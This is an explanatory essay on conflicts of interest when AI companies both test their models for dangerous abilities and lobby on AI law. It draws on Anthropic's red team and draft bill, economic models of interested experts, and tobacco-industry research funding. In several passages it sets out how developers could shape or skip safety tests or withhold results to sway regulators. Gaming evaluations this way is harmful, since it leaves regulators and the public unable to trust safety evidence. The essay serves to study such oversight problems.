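# Conflicts of interest when AI companies both assess AI risk and lobby on AI policy

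## How one company comes to assess risk and argue for policy

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and make money by selling access to them. They also test the models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Governments and the public get much of what they know about these dangers from the companies' tests. The same companies try to influence laws addressing the dangers by publishing policy proposals, sending staff to testify, lobbying, and circulating draft bills. A company that both measures a danger and campaigns over the rules for it has a conflict of interest.

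### What the term means

In medical ethics, a conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment about a primary one. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, which is close to an accusation. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, set out the usual analysis in a 1993 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on it in 2009 and gave the definition above in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*.

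The primary interest is the purpose a professional role serves, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. The committee regarded most of these as legitimate and objected only when they outweighed the primary interest in a decision. Conflict-of-interest policies focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition, not because it is more corrupting. For a frontier developer assessing its own model, the primary interest is public safety. The secondary interests include revenue, a lead over rivals, legislation the company finds acceptable and a reputation for being careful.

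The conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. The committee called a finding of conflict "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional", so saying that Anthropic or OpenAI has one does not accuse anybody there of lying. The committee looked at circumstances rather than motives because outsiders can rarely establish why someone reached a conclusion, and because a financial interest can sway people who do not notice it. The reply "judge my work and not my pay" fails when the people affected cannot judge the work, or when the few who are competent to judge it can do so only after the damage is done. AI testing has this problem because repeating a company's test requires access to the company's model.

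### Assessment, management and advocacy

Chemical regulators faced a related problem forty years ago. Critics had challenged US agencies' decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde insulation, and Congress asked for a study of how agencies judge such hazards. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often called the Red Book. The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* describes the book's four-part framework for risk assessment. Assessors establish whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the substance people encounter. Then they combine the answers into a description of the risk.

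Assessing the risk of an AI model means finding out what harm it could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Nobody has a dose-response curve for a language model, so estimates of likelihood and severity depend more on judgment than they do in toxicology.

Risk management is deciding what to do about an assessed risk, which takes value judgments as well as facts. A company assesses risk when it tests whether a model can find exploitable flaws in a web browser. If the model can, the company manages that risk by deciding whether to release the model anyway, given that the people who repair browsers would also gain. Policy advocacy is any effort to influence laws or rules, including lobbying, testimony, public comments, draft bills and political spending. An advocate may rely on sound risk assessment throughout and still ask for a policy whose merits the assessment does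 not settle.

### From a test to a draft bill

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has left a public trail of its work on cyber risk that runs from laboratory tests to Congress.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the company's own models for dangerous abilities. In one project, described by SiliconANGLE (2026), the team had Claude scan the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities, then tested whether the model could develop exploits for them on its own. Logan Graham has led the team since November 2022. The biography that Graham (2025) supplied to Congress describes his job as "evaluating and enhancing" the advanced capabilities of AI models, which makes the same person responsible for measuring an ability and improving it.

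Since March 2026 the red team has been part of the Anthropic Institute, an internal research body that started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. Six months earlier, Clark was head of policy, and *Fortune* described the red team as unique among AI companies in having a mandate both to evaluate models and to publicise its findings. Commenting on that arrangement, Jen Weedon, a Columbia University lecturer who studies red teaming, said that a red team's place in the organisation chart shapes its incentives, according to IGP's *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025). When Anthropic announced the Institute, it did not say who Clark reports to.

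A result like the Firefox one belongs in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, test results and safeguards. The Advanced AI Framework, a policy paper by Anthropic (2026), proposed that the law require such cards to summarise test methods and results, the model's capabilities and limitations, and any change to the company's earlier risk assessments. Developers could redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, provided they noted the nature of the redaction. The developer issues the card in its own name, so the testers' superiors make the final decision on what goes into it.

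The next step is the safety framework, the developer's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework typically sets thresholds of ability at which the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. Someone has to choose each threshold and rule on results that fall near it, so at this step the company moves from assessing risk to managing it. Anthropic's proposal would have each developer name the corporate officer primarily accountable for the framework and describe how it can be amended. The decision therefore rests with an executive of a company whose revenue depends on releasing models.

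Advocates in Anthropic's Public Policy organisation wrote the policy paper, the Advanced AI Framework. The organisation, led by Sarah Heck, is separate from the Institute and covers subjects on which the company "has defined priorities and perspectives", including model safety, export controls and infrastructure investment. Its announcement does not name Heck's superior either. Cyberattack reappears in the paper as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The Advanced AI Framework would impose duties on developers that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It states that "self-assessment is not enough" and would also require outside evaluators.

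The last step is Congress, though events did not strictly follow the order given here. Graham, the head of the testing team, was a witness at a House hearing on 17 December 2025, half a year before the policy paper. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would allow the government to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and the bill would override some state AI laws. A company spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June paper.

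The June paper and the draft bill do not match well on the power to block a model. One option the paper offered lawmakers would let an agency ask for a ban on new releases when a developer had skipped a required report, used an evaluator with a stake in the outcome, or deployed models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The risk did not have to be imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, read the draft as the company's business interests winning out over its safety concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates also objected and that Anthropic said it would revise the text. None of this shows that the Firefox test led to any clause of the bill, only that the two deal with the same subject. A test of Claude's skill at exploiting browsers could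 not have established whether the right figure was 50 casualties or 5.

The people along this path also work together more than an organisation chart shows. Anthropic advertised a job as a "critical bridge" to outside evaluators and government safety institutes. The person hired would connect them with the company's policy staff, lawyers, Frontier Red Team and other safety researchers.

OpenAI also both assesses AI risk and argues for policy. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's paper, the company pointed to emerging abilities that raise concerns about cyber offence and biological misuse, and recommended a federal law. The two companies saw similar dangers but asked for different rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical markup of OpenAI's text, the evaluator in OpenAI's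 scheme could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's June proposal would let the government do so.

### Why the developers hold the evidence

This arrangement arose without anyone designing it, because developers already have what risk assessment requires. Testing a frontier model takes access to the model, preferably in versions with the safeguards removed, a great deal of computing power, and people who know how to draw out abilities that a casual user would miss. Developers also have data on how their models are used. Another team in the Anthropic Institute studies how people use Claude, and in early 2026 it published a study of when and why workers let AI agents act on their own. Anthropic has said that the Institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and its critics agree on this point. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing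 Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trace developers' power over evaluation to that same information. Because developers hold the data, logs and model access, they largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees.

Regulators have few substitutes for AI companies' own risk assessments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluators have had to work with limited access and very short deadlines. Citing earlier legal scholarship, Dickinson (2026) writes in *Law Proofing the Future* that agencies facing a new technology generally lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate it comprehensively, which is one reason they turn to the industry's own experts.

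The National Research Council's committee saw something similar with chemicals. It recommended no radical reorganisation of the agencies, because it thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not supply. Reformers of AI testing might find that discouraging, but AI developers already have a good part of the missing data on their servers.

### Should the same company do both jobs?

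Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the fullest case for a company both assessing AI risk and arguing for policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a strategy of building AI carefully, publishing detailed analyses of its risks so that society can oversee it better, and arguing for suitable laws. Under this strategy, rivals then copy the good practices, partly because recruits and customers ask for them.

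A simpler argument, which does not depend on Amodei's strategy, is that the developer often learns of a danger first. If it found that its model could write working attacks on a common browser and kept quiet, everyone who uses the browser would be worse off. The developer may also know which legal provisions would work. The June paper recommends that evaluators see the unredacted risk report and use the developer's most capable models, and that agencies consider assigning highly rated evaluators at random so that companies cannot pick lenient ones. A legislator without technical staff might not think of these provisions, which would constrain Anthropic as well as other companies.

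Against this stands the ordinary suspicion that Kalkar and colleagues express when they write that AI companies "set their own rules and grade their own homework". Amodei's account adds a complication of its own. By his reasoning the strategy works better for a company in the lead, so commercial success, a secondary interest in the Institute of Medicine's terms, becomes a means of serving the primary one. He concedes "a real tension", since a leader also speeds up the whole field, and says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. That may well be so. It does not remove the conflict, and it makes the point at which profit begins to outweigh safety harder to see, perhaps for people inside the company as well. (Whether public warnings of danger, like those Amodei and others issued in autumn 2026, bring commercial advantage is a dispute of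 its own.)

The argument that developers should weigh in on policy because of what they know seems strongest for testing and disclosure, where their silence would do the most harm. It still has some force on what access evaluators need. It is much weaker on how many deaths should trigger a ban or whether federal law should override state law, because developers have no special expertise on those questions and a large stake in the answers.

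### Capture

Critics of the double role usually call the danger they see regulatory capture. In the classic 1971 version of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He told researchers to infer a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this test is far too easy to meet, because every regulation moves money around and someone always gains.

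Their own definition is stricter. Capture occurs when industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, a critic has to

- put forward an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong,
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and
- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

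Carpenter and Moss apply the test to an 1892 letter that capture theorists often cite. In it, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would come to take the "business and railroad view of things". The letter records one interested observer's prediction, so it can't establish what the commission did. Similarly, Anthropic's draft bill is good evidence that the company acted to shape the law, but a draft in circulation has not shifted any policy. Carpenter and Moss also hold that capture comes in degrees. In its weak form, industry influence reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation.

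Regulatory capture could push AI law in different directions. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (2024). The experts' main worries were an absence of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favours some goals at the expense of others. Dickinson, who is sceptical of new technology laws in general, worries about rules that entrench the largest firms.

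Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, coined the term "information capture" for gaining control over regulatory decisions through excessive information and the cost of dealing with it. Her main examples are pollution rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The law obliges an agency to consider all the comments it receives, but does almost nothing to make commenters select or condense what they submit. Companies with money and technical staff keep sending material, public-interest groups drop out because they can no longer afford to read it, and the agency is left dealing mainly with the industry. In Wagner's account, this can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure and nobody in the industry is trying to manipulate them.

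In nine of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted, experts named information management as a channel of influence. They named agenda-setting (15), advocacy (13) and the capture of academic research (10) more often. These counts reflect experts' impressions and do not measure how much influence companies have. Wagner's mechanism fits AI imperfectly because she wrote about agencies overwhelmed with documents, while frontier developers can influence a decision just as well by not running tests or not publishing results. An agency that depends on these developers may receive more technical material than its staff can check and still have little way to find out what is missing.

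## What a regulator can learn from an expert with an interest

A regulator that gets its evidence from AI developers knows roughly what they stand to gain, and can allow for it. Economists have studied how well this works since the early 1980s, usually with salesmen, lobbyists or prosecutors as the experts instead of AI companies. In their models, an expert knows more than a decision-maker, or controls what the decision-maker will find out, and the two want different decisions. Even though the decision-maker understands the expert's interest and reasons without error, some information is lost. How much is lost depends on whether the decision-maker can check the evidence, who chose the test, and whether anyone with the opposite interest is also looking for evidence.

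### Allowing for a known interest

Suppose that one in five new AI models is dangerous. A neutral assessor raises an alarm for 90% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, for 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the 200 dangerous ones produce 180 alarms and the 800 safe ones produce 80. So 180 of the 260 alarms are correct, and a regulator who hears an alarm should use Bayes' rule to update the probability of danger from 20% to about 69%.

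An assessor that gains from alarm, perhaps because it sells protection against AI attacks, might sound the alarm about 98% of 200 dangerous models and 50% of 800 safe ones. That makes 196 correct alarms and 400 false ones, so an alarm raises the probability of danger only to about 33%. But this assessor reassures the regulator about 404 models, and only four of them are dangerous. Its reassurance therefore lowers the probability of danger to about 1%, compared with 3% after a neutral assessor's reassurance.

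The same arithmetic works for a developer that gains from reassurance because it wants to release its model. In the last row of the table, the developer is assumed to have the opposite habits, raising alarms about half of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones.

| Assessor | Alarm rate, dangerous models | Alarm rate, safe models | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after reassurance |
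|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Gains from alarm | 98% | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| Gains from reassurance | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

In each row, the strength of a statement as evidence depends on how much more often the assessor makes it when it is true than when it is false. An assessor with an interest makes more false statements that favor the interest, so all its statements favoring the interest are weaker evidence. It also makes fewer false statements against the interest, which is why an old rule of thumb holds that a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra belief.

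A regulator can use the rule to decide how to treat an admission, but the rule is a poor reason to wait for one. The developer in the last row keeps quiet about 100 of the 200 dangerous models, while the neutral assessor misses 20.

The percentages in this example are made up. The economists try to derive such percentages by modeling what an expert with a given interest would choose to report.

### Evidence the regulator can check

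Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied "games of persuasion", in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, can withhold data from a decision-maker but can't falsify it. He concluded that the firm ends up disclosing everything, even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year.

Suppose every developer runs a safety test with scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and at first only those scoring above 90 publish. The regulator infers that the silent developers average 45. A developer that scored 80 doesn't want to be treated as a 45, so it publishes, as does every other developer above 45. The silent developers now average 22.5, so those above 22.5 publish, and in the next round those above about 11 do too. This continues until the regulator takes silence to mean the worst possible score, because any silent group with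 different scores has members above its average, and they do better by publishing. Milgrom called the regulator's final attitude "extreme skepticism".

The argument holds only if the regulator can tell when information is missing. Milgrom acknowledged that he had in effect assumed the decision-maker could verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and that this assumption was extreme. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that company managers can withhold bad news when investors don't know whether they have any news. Smith, in his Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets*, works out how bad the news must be before managers withhold it.

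With the scores used above, suppose that a quarter of developers have no test result and cannot prove that they lack one. Their models average 50. Developers with scores below 33 now stay silent too. They make up another quarter of the total and average about 17, so the silent developers as a group average about 33. The regulator therefore treats even the most dangerous model as a 33, and any developer with a lower score gains by staying silent. Even if only one developer in a hundred lacked a result, those with scores below about 9 would still stay silent.

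In Dye's model, chance decides who has a result. An AI developer can decide for itself, so one that expects bad news can skip the test and then truthfully report that it has nothing to disclose. The remedy would be to make testing compulsory, or to have developers register each test before they run it. Silence would then be bad news again. (Medicine adopted registration of trials after long experience with selective publication.)

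Milgrom also considered a decision-maker who can take in only a few of the results. The firm then reports its most favourable ones. If a developer runs 40 tests on a middling model, with scores scattered evenly from 0 to 100, the ten best will average about 87. A regulator who knows there were 40 tests can assume the other 30 scored no better than the worst of the published ten, but it can't make that inference without knowing the total. Sending all 40 reports may not help a regulator that lacks the staff to read them, which was Wagner's complaint about pollution rules.

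Disclosure can also fail for innocent reasons, since publishing a result may give away trade secrets or help attackers. In a version that Smith sets out, if disclosure sets the sender back by the equivalent of ten points on the 100-point scale, every score below 20 would stay hidden. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds the case of a sender who isn't sure what the audience wants to hear. AI developers are often in that position, since a model that finds flaws in browsers attracts security companies as customers and worries regulators. When the same result is good news to one audience and bad news to another, a regulator can't reliably infer from silence that the result was bad.

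### Claims nobody can check

Much of what developers tell regulators, such as a judgment that the remaining risk is low or that safeguards will hold up next year, comes with no evidence an outsider could verify. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sensible listener can learn from it.

Suppose the right amount of freedom to allow a model is a number between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The developer knows this number, but the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator chooses a level of freedom and wants it to match the number. The developer wants the level to be higher than the number by an amount b, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level it wanted.

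The regulator can't rely on exact reports here. If it believed them, the developer would add b to the true figure. The regulator would learn to subtract b, the developer would add more, and soon the regulator would learn nothing from the figures. Vague reports can still be credible, because claiming the next broad category up would change the regulator's decision by a large step, often by more than the developer wants.

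So the developer reveals only which of several intervals contains the number, and the regulator responds with the midpoint of that interval. For this to be stable, a developer whose number is on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two responses, so its preferred level, the boundary plus b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, an MIT lecture on cheap talk, writes this condition as an equation for the boundaries, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it.

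With N intervals, the extra lengths are 4b, 8b and so on up to 4b(N − 1), which add up to 2N(N − 1)b. The whole range has length 1, and the shortest interval needs some length of its own, so

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The largest whole number N that satisfies this condition is the greatest number of distinct messages the developer can usefully send. The actual number may be lower, because there is always another stable outcome in which the developer sends random messages and the regulator ignores them.

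If b = 1/20, the developer wants slightly more freedom than the regulator would grant if it knew the truth. The left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the limit. The intervals run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1, and the regulator responds with 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. Even three coarse messages cut the regulator's average loss by about four-fifths compared with hearing nothing. But if b is 1/4 or more, even two messages can't satisfy the condition, and nothing the developer says is of any use. A disagreement of a quarter of the scale between a company and its regulator doesn't seem extraordinary.

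The unequal intervals show again that a developer's statements are more informative when they go against its interest. The regulator learns the right level to within 0.13 when the developer recommends tight restrictions, but learns only that the level is in the upper 53% of the range when the developer recommends a lot of freedom.

*Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) finds that this pattern can reverse when the expert has to spend resources to get information before giving advice. In one version of the model, an expert biased towards a larger action can be more precise when recommending a larger action. More generally, the expert in the model always passes on everything it has learned, and any vagueness comes from what it chose not to find out. If AI developers behave like this, a regulator suspicious of a vague report may find nothing more in the company's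 internal files and would have to demand tests instead.

Wolitzky notes that with these squared losses both sides do better when messages are more informative. A developer therefore loses when it isn't believed, and has its own reason to accept checks on its claims. Krishna and Morgan (2018), in *Cheap Talk*, list longer exchanges, additional experts and contracts as other ways to get more information from an expert. Publicity may also help. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, found that a sender with two audiences can sometimes be informative in public when it could not be in private. A developer might like to tell customers that its model is powerful and tell officials that it is harmless, but it can't easily do both in the same document. This is a reason to prefer published statements to confidential briefings, at least where security allows.

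Penalties for false statements would give developers more reason to tell regulators the truth. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats checkable disclosure and cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, as two ends of a continuum. Most of what a developer tells a regulator probably falls between them.

### Choosing the test

An expert who reports every result truthfully can still sway the decision by choosing what to test and how. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. Its numerical example also applies to a company that would profit if a regulator restricted competing models that are openly downloadable.

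The regulator thinks that 30% of these models are dangerous and will restrict a model if the probability of danger reaches 50%. It would restrict no models without a test and 30 in every 100 with a perfect test. The company, which wants restrictions, can get more of them with a less accurate test that flags all 30 dangerous models and 30 of the 70 safe ones. Testers might produce this result by giving each model more expert help than any real attacker would have. Half of the 60 flagged models are dangerous, so a flag raises the probability of danger to exactly 50% and the regulator restricts all 60. The company has doubled the chance of restriction, from 0.3 with a perfect test to 0.6, without hiding or misreporting anything.

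The regulator knows how and why the company designed the test, and its 50% estimate already accounts for this. Under Bayes' rule, the regulator's beliefs only have to average out to the original 30%, and they do, with 60 models at 50% and 40 at zero. The company gains because going up to 50% triggers action, while going down to zero doesn't hurt the company, since the regulator wasn't going to act anyway.

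The company's test doesn't help the regulator if it considers wrongly restricting a safe model as bad as wrongly leaving a dangerous one alone. Out of every 100 models, the regulator would wrongly leave 30 dangerous ones alone without a test, and it wrongly restricts 30 safe ones when it uses the company's test.

The test's all-clears, however, are always right. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells some customers that a car is not for them so that the others will be more willing to pay. An expert can make statements against its interest as part of a strategy. Such statements are true and the regulator should believe them, but they do not make what the same expert says in its own favour more credible.

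If the regulator allows releases by default, a company that wants to avoid restrictions prefers not to test in this model, because test results can only hurt it. Suppose instead that the regulator blocks every release unless the probability of danger is at most 10%. The company now needs a test, and the test that serves it best passes all 70 safe models and about 8 of the 30 dangerous ones. A stricter limit would let fewer dangerous models through. Requiring developers to show safety before release therefore leads to much better tests than requiring regulators to show danger.

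A regulator can also run a test of its own. After a 50% alarm it is undecided, so even a small extra test would be valuable. Kamenica and Gentzkow also point out that the expert would have to run a fully revealing test if the decision-maker could commit in advance to the expert's least favourite decision whenever any doubt remained. In practice, that means fixing the standard of evidence before anyone sees results, and sticking to it.

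All this assumes that the company can't suppress a result once it exists. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is reasonable for drug trials, because the US Food and Drug Administration receives the design in advance, and for tobacco companies that commission outside studies in public view. The assumption fits less well for an AI company's internal tests, which outsiders may not know about until the company publishes. But that secrecy would not let the company do better than 0.6, because Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no weaker form of commitment gives the sender more. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a case closer to a system card, in which the reader can't tell whether an official report reflects what the leader wanted.

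The result also depends on the decision being yes-or-no. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a second example, in which a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who can set policy anywhere on a scale. The lobbyist's best choice is then a fully revealing study or none at all, except in a borderline case where it is indifferent. They note that this doesn't match the common finding that industry-funded studies favour the industry. Perhaps the audiences for those studies aren't fully rational, or the sponsors distort results afterwards. Either way, rules with a single sharp threshold, like those in many safety frameworks, give the party that designs the test more opportunity to influence the decision through its design than rules that tighten by degrees do.

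### Opposing advocates

Courts deal with interested experts by hearing both sides. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) used an economic model to show why two partisans can uncover more than one neutral investigator can, even if the investigator is honest. The decision-maker in the model can't observe how hard anyone has looked, so it can reward people only according to the resulting decision.

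Suppose, for illustration, that a search for evidence of danger and a search for evidence of safety each succeed 40% of the time. If only one search succeeds, the regulator changes its policy in the direction that evidence supports. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the policy doesn't change.

If a neutral investigator earns a bonus when the policy changes, one search gives a 40% chance of earning it. A second search raises that chance by only 8 percentage points, to 48%, because the second finding often cancels the first. If searches succeeded more than half the time, the second search would lower the chance of a bonus. Paying the bonus when the policy stays the same would not solve the problem, because the policy also stays the same when nobody has searched.

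The two searches could instead go to two advocates, each of whom earns a bonus if the policy moves its way. An advocate who searches has a 24% chance of the bonus (0.4 × 0.6, since its own search must succeed and its opponent's must find nothing), and one who doesn't search has no chance. That is three times the incentive the neutral investigator had for the second search, so a much smaller bonus is enough to get both searches done.

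Later work mostly supports the value of opposition. Gentzkow and Kamenica found that more competition among persuaders can't reduce the information they reveal and tends to increase it. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) studied persuaders whose interests are exactly opposed. If there are only two possibilities, such as dangerous or safe, the regulator always learns the whole truth unless none of the persuaders cares what the regulator believes.

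AI regulation doesn't fit the conditions for these results well. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) observe in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit to payments that depend on the outcome. A regulator doesn't set the rewards of an AI company or of the groups that campaign against it. Ravindran and Cui's persuaders can all run their own experiments, but a campaign group that wants strict rules usually can't test the models of the developer it opposes. Rival developers have the technical staff, but each lacks access to the others' unreleased models, and on many rules they want the same thing. If five companies all oppose a testing requirement, for example, the regulator hears only one side from them. To benefit from opposition, a regulator probably has to arrange access for the opponents.

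Wolitzky describes a cruder method. The regulator asks two experts the same question and, if their answers differ, makes a decision that both of them hate. Telling the truth is then a stable outcome. Wolitzky concedes that assuming such a decision exists is not necessarily realistic. Two companies with a shared interest could also agree on the same false answer.

### Sincere bias, reputation and unknown motives

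The experts in these models want a particular decision and choose their reports or tests to get it. People at AI companies may simply believe what suits their employer. Some joined because they already thought its approach was right. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) covers part of this by extending the model of test choice to parties who start from different beliefs. But penalties for lying won't deter an assessor who is sincerely mistaken, and an internal investigation would find no lie. The arithmetic in the table still applies, since it depends only on how often an assessor sounds the alarm, not why, but the regulator can no longer work out those rates from financial interests. A safety researcher with no stake in alarm, but a strong belief in the danger, might have the same rates of 98% and 50% as the company that sells protection.

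Most of the models also describe a single encounter, while companies and regulators meet repeatedly. Smith points out that managers announce bad news more often than the disclosure models can explain, and suggests that they want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe a variant of cheap talk in which the decision-maker has some information of its own and an expert who cares enough about seeming honest reveals everything. Reputation should therefore encourage honesty about claims that events or outside tests soon confirm or refute, such as whether a safeguard stops a known kind of attack. It works badly for claims about rare catastrophes, because a developer that puts the yearly chance of disaster at one in 10,000, when it is really one in 100, will most likely look right for decades.

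Finally, the regulator may not know which way the expert is biased. Blume and colleagues summarise a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the listener is unsure of the expert's bias but still learns something. In that model, an expert who shares the listener's aims can be exact about low values, though not about high ones. With the table's numbers, if the regulator thinks an assessor is equally likely to gain from alarm and from reassurance, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 20% to about 42%, and reassurance lowers it to about 8%. With a neutral assessor, the probabilities would be 69% and 3%. The regulator also can't tell which of the expert's statements go against the expert's interest, so it loses the strongest evidence an interested expert can offer.

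## Funding and steering research: tobacco and AI

In the economists' models, everyone agrees on the question, and the expert decides only how to test it and what to report. An industry can also influence which questions scientists ask. It can fund some lines of research and not others, choose who gets its data, and bring scientists who already agree with it before legislators. None of this requires anyone to falsify a result. The best-known case is tobacco, because lawsuits forced the cigarette companies to hand over millions of internal documents.

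### The cigarette makers' research council

In 1952 *Reader's Digest* reported on studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and by 1954 demand for cigarettes was falling. Tobacco companies responded with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) quotes its promise to treat people's health as "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". People inside the companies already accepted the studies' findings.

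The companies also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. They said it would pay independent scientists to find out whether smoking caused lung cancer. John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, had persuaded the chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, and that they could use it to sow doubt, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024).

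By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers, many of them good. It looked like an ordinary funder, with an advisory board of respected scientists, but some grants never went before the board. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero found from the documents that from 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions themselves. Between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects", which lawyers helped to choose, design and publicise.

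Those who controlled the funding rejected proposals that assumed nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They preferred research on basic cancer biology or on other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. The companies' law firms paid for similar work on genes, stress and low-protein diets. In a 1978 memo, the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that the special projects were also meant to find scientists and doctors who might testify in lawsuits or before legislators. In 1986, another of the company's lawyers advised that its parent should "cease producing information" abroad that could help people suing it.

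The industry did much the same with second-hand smoke. In 1988 three cigarette makers founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which funded research projects. Outside scientists reviewed projects worth $11.2 million between 1989 and 1993, and 70% of these projects were about pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A board of tobacco executives separately approved another $4 million of projects, almost two-thirds of them about second-hand smoke. Most of the projects the board approved measured how much smoke people were exposed to rather than its effects on them. This suited the industry, which claimed the exposure was too small to matter. Six of the centre's grant holders testified at government hearings, and all six supported the industry's position.

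Disclosing industry funding didn't always help readers. After Takeshi Hirayama linked passive smoking to lung cancer in 1981, tobacco companies paid for a Japanese study to challenge his result. A law firm managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it. The published paper had one author, an industry consultant, and acknowledged only "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry". One of the Japanese investigators, who had kept the original data, later reported that the paper had left some of it out and that including all the data changed the conclusion.

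### What the money bought

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) measured how closely the conclusions of 106 reviews followed their authors' ties to tobacco companies. It also rated the quality of each review. Thirty-nine reviews (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, including 29 of the 31 by authors with industry ties and 10 of the 75 by other authors.

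Bero later put the difference at about 90 times, which is an odds ratio. The odds of a "no harm" conclusion were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, a ratio of about 94, or 88 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year. The difference in percentages is smaller, about seven times, with 94% of reviews by authors with ties finding no harm compared with 13% of the rest. The exact odds ratio is very uncertain because only two reviews by authors with ties disagreed with the industry, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

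After Barnes and Bero accounted for industry ties, neither a review's quality nor whether it was peer reviewed predicted its conclusion. A reader who ignored funding and judged a review only by its quality would therefore have had little warning that industry ties might have influenced its conclusion.

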